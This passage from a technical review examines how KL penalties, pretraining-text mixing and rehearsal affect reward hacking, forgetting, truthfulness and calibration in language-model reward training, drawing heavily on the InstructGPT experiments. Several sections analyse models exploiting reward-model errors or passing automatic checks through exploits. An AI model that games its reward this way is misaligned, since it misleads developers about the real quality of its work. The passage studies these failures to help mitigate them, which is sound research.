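Under the power law, the model can achieve the same gain with almost no KL divergence by producing a more extreme error less often. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy can reach any chosen average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. When the heavy tail comes from the error, this policy can have a true value no better than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

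If the reward is light-tailed, the possible gain approaches zero as the allowed divergence shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular training method. They find that the tail of the discrepancy between a measure and the goal determines whether pursuing the measure becomes useless or harmful.

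The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the reference model, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty.

They also tested two open reward models and found their rewards consistent with light tails. Rewards from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal across 16,000 texts from a chat model, but its rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found none that would justify the penalty. Using the best one in 1% of answers would incur a penalty of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove light-tailed error.

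### When error depends on quality

The weakest assumption in the positive result is that the scorer's errors are independent of an answer's true quality. A scorer can overrate a bad answer because it sounds convincing, in a way that it can't overrate a good one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. They suspect this is why earlier experiments found that true quality declines when training optimizes too heavily for a reward model's score, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent.

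Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light tails aren't enough. True value follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on answers whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and none on the rest. The errors average zero at every true value. But almost all the highest-scoring answers have large errors, so stricter selection for high scores brings their average true value only to about 1, instead of raising it without limit. They give the limit as 0, but the true values of the selected answers concentrate near 1, the top of the range in which errors occur.

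Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases of dependence. When value and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the average true value of answers scoring above a high threshold $m$ is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

This is always positive if true value varies more than the error, so harder selection still helps. It can be negative if the error varies more. For example, with $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of measured reward. In their other case, a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where true value is smallest, and selection drives true value to its minimum. That is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, which only returns true value to the original model's level.

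### Rewards from automatic checks

A check that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure can't produce catastrophic Goodhart, because no error is larger than 1. But the positive result doesn't apply either, because true value is also bounded and the error depends on it, since only bad answers can wrongly pass and only good ones can wrongly fail. Other automatic rewards are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent's profits, which are heavy-tailed. Capping that reward would remove the tail, but it would also remove the agent's reason to avoid enormous losses.

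For pass/fail checks, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to accepted answers, with their relative odds unchanged. So the exploit's share in this limit depends on how common it was in the reference model relative to other answers that pass. Suppose the reference model uses the exploit once in a million answers. If it solves a problem honestly 30% of the time, the exploit makes up only about three in a million answers in the limit. If it solves the problem honestly once in ten million answers, the exploit makes up 91%. The KL penalty therefore offers little protection on problems that are impossible or too hard for the model.

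Real training may not preserve those odds, because a network can't represent every distribution. In Dymetman's example with five possible outputs, one policy passes 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original mix of accepted answers. Another passes 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. At small $\beta$, the second policy scores higher on the objective. For the same reason, an exploit that always passes would score higher than honest attempts that sometimes fail.

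The penalty can hurt when the original mix is worse than what training would otherwise reach. *Wrong the Same Way* simulated one condition in which training made hacks rarer. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that hacks must stay rare if both their probability under the reference model and the KL divergence from that model are small. A limit of 0.08 nats would hold the one-in-a-million exploit to about 1% at most, but it would also stop training from raising an honest success rate of 30% above about 49%.

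### Equally likely answers

The penalty also favors true answers only to the extent that the reference model already gives them higher probability. At the optimum, the odds between two answers are their reference odds times $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in their rewards. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, that when the reference model gives two outputs equal probability, only the reward separates them. For example, if a true answer and a false one are equally likely under the reference model, and raters slightly prefer the false one, so that its reward is 0.1 higher, then with $\beta$ at 0.02 the false answer becomes 148 times as likely as the true one. A larger $\beta$ would narrow the ratio but never reverse it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*,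 likewise find that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

The penalty helps when the reference model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, but only in proportion to $\beta$. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2 and $\beta=0.02$, a reward advantage of just 0.022 for the false answer makes the two answers equally likely after training. The trained model can therefore retain the reference model's knowledge and still give false answers.

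### Predictive models in new situations

A reference model that predicts better isn't necessarily safer to stay close to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an idealised predictor that learns from the actions of trusted people. In a new situation, a careful predictor must give meaningful probability to those people behaving in some simple but unusual way, because their past actions don't rule it out. A reward-trained agent can then adopt that behaviour with only a modest KL divergence from the predictor, even if the trusted people would never act that way.

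After an unprecedented event, some near-optimal policy provably stays within a limited KL divergence of an idealised predictor. The limit is roughly the length of the shortest descriptions of the event and the goal, and it doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. The idealised predictor isn't computable, so the theorem doesn't describe present models directly.

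An experiment with the Mixtral base model supports part of the argument. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Cohen and colleagues limited the agent's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student's silence earned a neutral score. The agent used most of the 20 nats on the first few empty replies, after which the base model predicted more of them. Because 20 nats averages less than 0.1 per token over the conversation, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence.

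One proposal is a more cautious anchor that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people. When those models disagree, the AI asks for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to build this anchor.

### What the penalty still achieves

Supporters of a KL penalty can reply that developers don't need it to be safe at the optimum. They need it to keep the model's answers close to those on which they fitted the reward, at least until they stop training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this argument a formal basis. It measures the loss from optimising an imperfect reward instead of the true one, counting the KL penalty in both cases. In the notation used here, that loss is at most

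$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\times\text{coverage}\times\text{variance of the reward error}$$

The variance is taken over the answers used to fit the reward, and coverage is the largest factor by which training makes any answer more common than it was in that set. If those answers came from the reference model in the exploit example, the bound is 0.0004 when $\beta$ is 0.2 and 25 when $\beta$ is 0.02. A bound of 25 is uninformative because the reward lies between 0 and 1.

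Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a guarantee that doesn't assume independence. It requires only that measured and true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the reference model's behaviour. True reward is sure to improve if the gain in measured reward, in standard deviations, exceeds

$$\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Raising the exploit's probability to 1% gives a $\chi^2$ of 100 and a KL of 0.08 nats, while raising it to 50% gives a $\chi^2$ of 250,000 and a KL of 6.2 nats. A chi-squared penalty would therefore deter rare exploits much more strongly than a KL penalty, but it would deter rare good answers just as strongly, because it depends only on the probabilities of answers.

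*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested, in four small grid worlds, whether any penalty weight would rank the intended policy above both the original safe policy and the hacking one. With a KL penalty and one standard type of policy, such a weight existed in all ten runs in one world and in none of the runs in the other three.

Whether a penalty delays reward hacking depends on the path training takes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compared ordinary training with a method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. Replacing it $k$ times should lead to the same optimum as dividing $\beta$ by $k$, yet the method achieved significantly higher true reward than ordinary training. A penalty can thus affect the outcome even when the optimum stays the same. But it may act too late. *A Theory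 of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a penalty weak enough to allow near-maximal reward can pull strongly on the model only after the probability of the best answers has fallen exponentially.

The penalty can't detect errors in the reward, so He and colleagues look for them by comparing the main reward with two other reward models. They penalise only the outputs that the main reward scores suspiciously high relative to the other two. In their image generators, penalising about 10% of samples was enough to prevent reward hacking. The method can't catch an error that all three reward models share.

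## The InstructGPT experiment: pretraining text mixed into reward training

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT at three sizes, each with and without the pretraining mix. This comparison directly tests whether prediction loss on web text changes how a model answers prompts, a question theory does not settle. The mix was meant to restore lost abilities, but the team also published scores for truthfulness and for how evenly the models spread their probability. The results are dated because the base model, GPT-3, is from 2020 and far weaker than current models, and because the reward came from human preferences, with no automatic checks.

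### How the two versions differed

The GPT-3 models had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues first trained each one for two passes on example answers written by people, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Reward training then ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer, on about 31,000 different prompts from OpenAI's customers. The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers at all three sizes. Both versions had a KL penalty with $\beta=0.02$.

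The version with the mix also trained on eight passages of pretraining text per episode, about two million in all, drawn at random from GPT-3's training data. The weight on this prediction loss, $\gamma$, was 27.8. The extra text doubled the training time. With only four passages per episode, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text during training. With 32, preliminary runs produced models that people rated higher, but training took several times as long.

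Both versions started from a model that had already been trained again on some pretraining text, so the comparison measures the effect of continuing this during reward training. The versions may also differ in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, because the team tried several rates and kept the models that people rated highest. Mixing in pretraining text made reward training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, the 1.3B and 6B runs broke down at the higher rates.

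### Lost abilities and their repair

Reward training without pretraining text mixed in lowered scores on several standard tests. SQuADv2 asks questions about a paragraph, including some that the paragraph doesn't answer. DROP asks questions that require reasoning over a passage, such as which age group in a town is the second largest. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Each test has a few-shot form, with solved examples at the start of the prompt, and a zero-shot form, without them. The scores at 175B were as follows.

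| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | Reward training without mix | Reward training with mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
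| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the lost performance on few-shot SQuADv2 and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. On DROP it recovered about three quarters of the loss when the prompt included examples, but only about 15% when it didn't. Much of that zero-shot loss may come from instruction tuning, since a 175B model with instruction tuning alone scored 15.8. The comparison is inexact because that model made 16 passes through the example answers, while the reward-trained models started from one that made two.

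Human raters' preferences on customers' prompts hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into reward training, although the larger models trained with the mix did slightly worse on prompts originally written for GPT-3.

The team then varied each restraint separately on the 1.3B-parameter model. A $\gamma$ of 20 or more reversed the score drops on SQuADv2 and DROP. Higher values also lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but only slightly at well-chosen settings. To test the KL penalty alone, the team set $\gamma$ to zero and raised $\beta$ as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. The reward fell sharply, and scores on the two tests still didn't fully recover.

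Instruction tuning can't have caused this failure by damaging the reference model, because the reference in these runs was the original GPT-3. A better explanation is that the penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, so it did little to preserve the model's skill at translating French or reading long passages. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data was critical. The choice of text therefore mattered more for preserving abilities than the strength of the penalty.

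Mixing in pretraining text didn't replace the KL penalty either. Human ratings were best when the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, was between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2. The poor ratings at 0 are consistent with the model exploiting errors in the reward model, which the prediction loss on web text evidently didn't prevent.

The benefit of mixing in pretraining text also shrank with longer training. When the team doubled reward training to 512,000 episodes, in three 1.3B runs with the mix, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The decline was small, but a value of $\gamma$ that works for one length of training may not work for a longer one. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes the same trade-off in reducing the alignment tax, with too large a weight on pretraining text interfering with learning from the reward and too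 small a weight achieving little.

### Why better prediction can mean more falsehoods

Pretraining text contains people's mistakes as well as their knowledge, so training on it can restore both. Ouyang and colleagues tested for such mistakes with the standard test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. One question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" Nothing in particular happens, but GPT-3's answer was that you may develop arthritis.

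Some false answers occur because a model has learned its training text poorly. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. Better prediction should fix that kind of error, but it can make what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods more common. These are false statements that are likely in the training text, such as the arthritis answer, and a model gives them because it has learned that text well.

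Suppose that 80% of the web pages that ask about knuckles repeat the arthritis myth and 20% correct it. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.8 has an average prediction loss of 0.50 on this choice. A model that nearly always gives the correct answer, with a probability of 0.01 for the myth, has a loss of 3.69. The truthful model's loss is much higher because it predicts the contents of these pages poorly.

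A model could avoid this by learning to tell which pages are reliable and giving users the kind of answers found on those pages. Prediction training rewards learning the difference, since the text that follows a question on a medical reference differs from the text that follows it on a folklore site. But prediction training doesn't determine which kind of page the model will imitate when a user asks a question.

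Early evidence fit this account. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Across all the questions, the share of true answers under the standard prompt fell from 37% for a model with 350 million parameters to 20% for the one with 175 billion.

Awkward wording doesn't seem to explain the decline. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rephrasing the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference. They allow that some questions may exploit subtler weaknesses unrelated to imitation.

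TruthfulQA counts an answer as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%. The test therefore also records whether answers are informative. A prompt that encouraged GPT-3 175B to be truthful raised its share of true answers from 20% to 58%, the highest of any model in the original study, but raised its share of answers that were both true and informative only from 18% to 21%. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the two measures.

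This problem has partly gone away in later models. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported that base models now seem to become more truthful with scale, though they still score well below chat models of similar ability. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues used human ratings to compare two versions of Llama 3 70B on 100 English questions. The base model answered 36% truthfully and the post-trained model 67%. Nearly all the answers from both were informative, so the post-trained model didn't score higher by declining to answer.

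Pretraining also doesn't steadily teach a model to separate what is true from what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test whose prompt contains obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model must then judge surprising truths and common misconceptions, and it will do badly if it has learned to go by how plausible a claim sounds. Performance on this test went up and down during pretraining. More prediction training could therefore make a model better or worse at such questions, depending on when it is applied.

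### Truthfulness with and without the mix

Ouyang and colleagues ran TruthfulQA with three prompts. The plain question prompt gives six sample questions with answers before the test question. The instruction prompt tells the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. The third prompt combines the instruction and the samples. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of answers that were true, and the second is the percentage that were both true and informative.

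| Prompt | Size | GPT-3 | Reward training without mix | Reward training with mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1.3B | 31.2 / 19.3 | 54.6 / 52.4 | 29.7 / 28.5 |
| Plain question | 6B | 22.0 / 18.6 | 58.6 / 57.4 | 47.6 / 46.4 |
| Plain question | 175B | 28.4 / 25.1 | 75.5 / 75.2 | 71.2 / 68.9 |
| Instruction | 1.3B | 34.0 / 21.2 | 63.4 / 55.9 | 35.5 / 33.9 |
| Instruction | 6B | 41.4 / 21.2 | 92.8 / 18.7 | 73.3 / 35.0 |
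| Instruction | 175B | 57.0 / 22.6 | 87.9 / 38.2 | 81.5 / 49.4 |
| Both | 1.3B | 33.5 / 21.8 | 80.7 / 78.9 | 32.2 / 24.2 |
| Both | 6B | 34.8 / 26.7 | 76.0 / 70.4 | 49.4 / 39.9 |
| Both | 175B | 43.8 / 24.2 | 94.4 / 58.8 | 61.0 / 31.5 |

Mixing in pretraining text lowered the percentage of true answers in all nine comparisons. On the plain question prompt, reward training without the mix had greatly raised truthfulness. Adding the mix cancelled the whole gain at 1.3B, about 30% of it at 6B and about 9% at 175B. The fall at 175B, from 75.5% to 71.2%, is only about twice the expected standard error for 817 questions, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But with the combined prompt, the same model's score fell by 33 points.

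The one exception in the mix's favour came with the instruction prompt, where the mix raised the percentage of answers that were both true and informative from 18.7% to 35.0% at 6B and from 38.2% to 49.4% at 175B. Without the mix, these models often gave answers that were true but uninformative. At 6B, such answers made up about 74% of the total, and the mix cut that to 38%.

The models with the mix answered more readily, but their answers weren't more reliable. False answers rose from 7% to 27% at 6B and from 12% to 19% at 175B. Excluding true but uninformative answers, the proportion of true answers fell from 72% to 57% at 6B and from 76% to 73% at 175B. Someone who wants answers might still prefer the mix here, but the prompt had asked the models not to answer when unsure, and the models without the mix followed that request more closely.

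All these figures come from an automatic judge, a language model trained to imitate human ratings. In a February 2022 blog post, Evans, Lin and Hilton, who built TruthfulQA, reported that the judge seemed to overrate InstructGPT's truthfulness and informativeness. Human raters gave InstructGPT lower scores than the judge did. InstructGPT often hedged, with openings such as "It is difficult to say definitively", and hedged answers in the judge's training data tended to be true.

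The bias would favour whichever version hedged more, so if the models without the mix hedged more, the table exaggerates the harm done by the mix. But human ratings collected by Ouyang and colleagues support the direction of the effect at the smallest size. The reward-trained models gave more true and informative answers than GPT-3, except for the 1.3B model with the mix, which did slightly worse.

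The way Lin and colleagues chose their questions could also have put the mix at a disadvantage. To get 437 of the 817 questions, they tested candidates on GPT-3 175B with a question-and-answer prompt and discarded any it consistently answered correctly. A model drawn back towards GPT-3 might inherit the errors this filter selected for. But on the plain question prompt, the mix did the least harm at 175B, the size used for filtering, so the filter can't be the main reason for the decline.

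Imitation of human error is a plausible cause. At 1.3B parameters, the model with the mix stayed within two percentage points of GPT-3's rate of true answers on all three prompts, as one would expect if the mix had brought back GPT-3's way of answering. Ouyang and colleagues warned that the mix may bring back bad behaviour present in pretraining data.

But we can't tell from the totals whether the two models made the same mistakes. It is also possible that a small network couldn't do well on both objectives, so the mix left it with less of what reward training had taught about avoiding myths. Larger networks, which have more capacity, did keep more of the gain on the plain question prompt.

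A developer could separate the two explanations by removing popular misconceptions from the mix and training again. Truthfulness should recover if imitation is the cause, but stay low if the two objectives compete for capacity. Ouyang and colleagues suggested removing toxic text from the mix and adding synthetic instructions to it, but left both to later work.

On some tasks, the benefits of reward training remained despite the mix. When customers' tasks required using only the supplied text, as in summaries, InstructGPT with the mix made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These tasks closely resemble the prompts used in reward training, where the reward acts directly on the answers.

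### How evenly the models spread their probability

The closest that the experiment came to measuring confidence was in two tests of social bias. Winogender has 120 pairs of sentences that differ in a pronoun, for example one in which a mechanic says that "he" has finished a repair and one with "she". CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs that differ in the group a person appears to belong to, often signalled only by a name. For each pair, Ouyang and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the two sentences, rescaled them to sum to one, and calculated the entropy:

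$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when the model assigns both sentences equal probability and 0 when it assigns all the probability to one. A split of 79 to 21 gives about 0.74 bits, and a split of 85 to 15 gives about 0.61. The team used entropy to measure bias, reasoning that an unbiased model would give the two sentences equal probability. Entropy also shows whether training has made a model's probabilities more lopsided.

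The team tested each pair with no instruction, with an instruction to complete the sentence respectfully, and with an instruction to complete it in a maximally biased and offensive way. The average entropies at 175B were as follows.

| Test | Instruction | GPT-3 | Reward training without mix | Reward training with mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | none | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender | respectful | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
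| Winogender | biased | 0.783 | 0.564 | 0.690 |
| CrowS-Pairs | none | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs | respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |
| CrowS-Pairs | biased | 0.353 | 0.223 | 0.205 |

When there was no instruction, mixing in pretraining text restored entropy to within 0.01 bits of GPT-3's on both tests at all three model sizes. When there was an instruction, the mix had no consistent effect. Across the three sizes, two tests and two instructions, it raised entropy in six cases and lowered it in six, and entropy stayed below GPT-3's in all twelve.

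Theory predicts this pattern when the prediction loss is on other text, because a bare sentence could come from a web page, whereas an instruction makes the prompt more like those that customers send. A developer who tested the mix only on bare sentences would have wrongly concluded that it completely restored the original probabilities.

On CrowS-Pairs, the respectful instruction lowered the entropy of the 175B model trained with the pretraining mix from 0.413 to 0.243. Some loss of entropy is appropriate when the instruction is to produce biased language, because the model should then give the more biased sentence a higher probability. GPT-3's entropy isn't the right target in that case. But the respectful instruction is to produce an unbiased completion, which should, if anything, make the probabilities more even. Ouyang and colleagues observed that the instructed models seemed more certain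 of their outputs whether or not those outputs followed a stereotype.

However, entropy does not measure calibration. A model that splits its probability 70 to 30 has an entropy of 0.88 bits whether its favoured answer is right 70% or 30% of the time. In these tests neither sentence is right, because a mechanic may be a man or a woman. A model could also return to GPT-3's average entropy while favouring different sentences.

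Ouyang and colleagues did not measure calibration, which is how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. For multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag (10,042 questions), they calculated a probability score for every option but published only the accuracy. Those scores could have shown whether reward training made the models overconfident on these questions and whether mixing in pretraining text prevented it. The result would have applied only to choosing between ready-made continuations, so answers that the models wrote to customers would have needed a separate test.

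## Later experiments that rehearse old text or old predictions

The InstructGPT experiment did not test calibration. *Preserving Pre-Trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-Tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) tested it, but on a different kind of model and with supervised fine-tuning instead of reward training.

### Calibration when word prediction continues

He and colleagues worked with RoBERTa, a network pretrained with log loss to fill in words hidden from a passage. Its guesses were fairly well calibrated. With 15% of the words hidden, as in pretraining, its expected calibration error was between 2.7 and 7.5 percentage points on seven collections of text. With half the words hidden, the error rose only to between 4.3 and 10.1 points.

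Developers usually turn such a network into a classifier by adding a new output layer and training on labelled examples, with no further word prediction. He et al. trained a classifier this way to mark pairs of questions as paraphrases or not. Its average confidence then rose to nearly 100% on Wikipedia passages, for which neither label made sense.

They next continued word prediction during the classification training, in two versions. One hid words in the task's own text and trained the network to restore them. The other hid words in Wikipedia text from RoBERTa's pretraining data and trained the network to match the probabilities the original RoBERTa gave them, which is a forward KL penalty on old text. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, averaged over five runs. In each pair of rows, the first gives the error on text like the classifier's training data, and the second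 gives the error on text from elsewhere.

| Task and test text | No word prediction | Word prediction on task text | Original model's predictions on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? Familiar text | 2.21 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| The same, unfamiliar text | 4.06 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Are two texts paraphrases? Familiar text | 2.44 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| The same, Twitter posts | 10.09 | 6.49 | 1.27 |
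| Which continuation is sensible? Familiar text | 1.38 | 0.91 | 1.94 |
| The same, unfamiliar text | 8.80 | 7.64 | 5.23 |

Rehearsal lowered the error in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point. The result on Twitter posts is the most striking, because the rehearsed text was neither from Twitter nor about paraphrase. The word-prediction loss did not act directly on the classifier's confidence, so any benefit had to come through the weights the two tasks share. Mixing in pretraining data could calibrate a chat model's answers only through the same kind of transfer, and theory does not settle whether that transfer happens.

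The table doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prediction loss. The two versions differ in their text and in what the network had to match, and the team also added a penalty on large internal activations and tuned the settings for each task. Other ways of staying near the original network helped too. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values gave the lowest error on unfamiliar text in the first task (0.87), but the error on the Twitter posts was still 8.01. For the last row, changing the classification loss did more than rehearsal alone. Training towards slightly less than full certainty on the right label, combined with rehearsal on Wikipedia text, lowered the error from 5.23 to 1.62.

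Supervised fine-tuning is only an analogy for reward training, because its loss is a proper scoring rule. The classifier became overconfident through forgetting and fitting a limited set of examples, but its objective didn't favour unsupported certainty, so rehearsal only had to counter the forgetting. A reward for correctness does favour unsupported certainty, and rehearsal would have to counteract it throughout training. A classifier also picks one label, whereas a chat model writes long answers. The experiment doesn't bear on honesty either, because the classifier makes no statements that could differ from what it represents as true.

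### Rehearsal against other ways of keeping old abilities

Early follow-up work to InstructGPT on reward training studied the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues chose a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining text is public. They tuned it on instructions and then trained it on a reward for helpful and harmless answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose and then fell.

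Weight averaging, which sets every weight somewhere between its values before and after reward training, kept the most ability for a given reward. It outperformed nearly all the alternatives that need no old text, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. Rehearsing pretraining text, in amounts up to four times the reward-training data, preserved reading comprehension better than averaging did, but preserved common sense and translation less well. Lin and colleagues suggest that the rehearsed sample, about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text, contained too little of what some abilities need. InstructGPT's pretraining mix had also restored some abilities more fully than others.

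The study also tested KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient preserved more ability, but again less efficiently than averaging. Below 0.05 the model collapsed before it reached its best reward, so the penalty helped stability even where it did little to preserve old abilities. These results can't be used to rank rehearsal against the KL penalty, because the model imitated a stored collection of top-scoring answers in the rehearsal runs but learned from answers it had just produced in the KL runs.

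Averaging might also restore some lost calibration, since it moves the model part of the way back towards its earlier state. We can't tell from these experiments, which measured only abilities such as translation and reading.

A model can rehearse old text by training on it with the ordinary prediction loss or with a penalty for changing its predictions on that text, such as forward KL. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods in supervised training, using a model with 205 million parameters that was pretrained on general web text and then trained on mathematical text. Both methods greatly reduced forgetting, and forward KL did slightly better than prediction loss. Rehearsing text sampled from the model itself worked as well as rehearsing the real pretraining text.

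The two losses had opposite effects on forgetting when the rehearsed text was unfamiliar. Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting by its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining text isn't public, so they substituted text from OLMo 3, an open project. Forward KL on this text almost eliminated the forgetting, but prediction loss on the same text made the model forget more than it did with no rehearsal. Marek and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because prediction loss makes the model learn a new body of text, while the KL penalty only discourages changes to its predictions.

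The tuned Llama model also produced rehearsal text when given only the marker that opens a document. The text resembled pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, a passage on Cinderella or some Python code. Developers who lack the original text can therefore still use rehearsal.

However, a penalty on changed predictions, like the usual KL penalty, also preserves any overconfidence that instruction tuning has caused. Self-generated documents that begin like web documents are still not conversations, so they could fail to cover instructed prompts, as InstructGPT's pretraining mix does.

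Marek and colleagues found one condition where no amount of rehearsal worked well. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without that loss. This slightly supports the idea that the smallest InstructGPT model lacked the capacity for both its objectives, though the models that showed this tradeoff were hundreds of times smaller.

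### Rehearsing the model's own answers during reward training

Rehearsing a model's old answers to task prompts stays closer to the prompts that matter than rehearsing old web pages does. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added this kind of rehearsal to reward training with automatic checks. Before training, they had the model attempt each question eight times. They put the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved at least six times into a rehearsal set and used the rest for reward training with no KL penalty. On the rehearsal set, the model received no reward and instead trained on correct answers sampled from it before reward training, which is how the team implemented forward KL.

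The task was to write database queries. The table compares this method with reward training alone and with the usual reverse KL penalty. Bird contains the same kind of problem as the training data, and Spider contains database problems from other domains. The last row averages six mathematics tests on which the model had 8 to 64 attempts per problem. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

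| Test | Before training | Reward alone | Usual KL penalty | Forward-KL rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, one attempt | 42.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Bird, any of 16 attempts | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Spider, one attempt | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 77.4 |
| Spider, any of 16 attempts | 93.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics, any of several attempts | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 |

Reward training improved accuracy on a single attempt, but when given sixteen tries, the trained model failed on some problems that the original model would have solved. The usual KL penalty recovered part of this loss on Bird and none of it on Spider, and in mathematics the model did worse with the penalty than without it. Forward-KL rehearsal preserved performance in mathematics.

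The direction of the divergence may not explain all of this, because Li and colleagues also removed the well-solved questions from reward training, which the comparison methods did not do. The usual penalty also doesn't always do damage. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, the model solved an average of 67.7% of problems in several attempts with reward alone, 68.0% with the usual penalty and 70.4% with forward-KL rehearsal.

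More rehearsal preserved more variety but lowered the reward. With a related, symmetrical divergence applied to every training question, the model solved 76.6% of Bird problems within sixteen attempts each, slightly more than before training. But its single-attempt score was 57.4%, lower than with reward training alone.

Li and colleagues did not aim to preserve calibration, and their method might well harm it, because the rehearsal set contains only answers that passed the check. If the original model solved a question in six of eight attempts, it gave the right answer about 75% of the time, and rehearsing only the successes pushes that figure towards 100%. The model keeps its variety of correct solutions, but rehearsal includes no failures from which it could relearn how often it was wrong. Full forward KL would include the failures in their original proportion, but Li and colleagues deliberately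 excluded them as noise.

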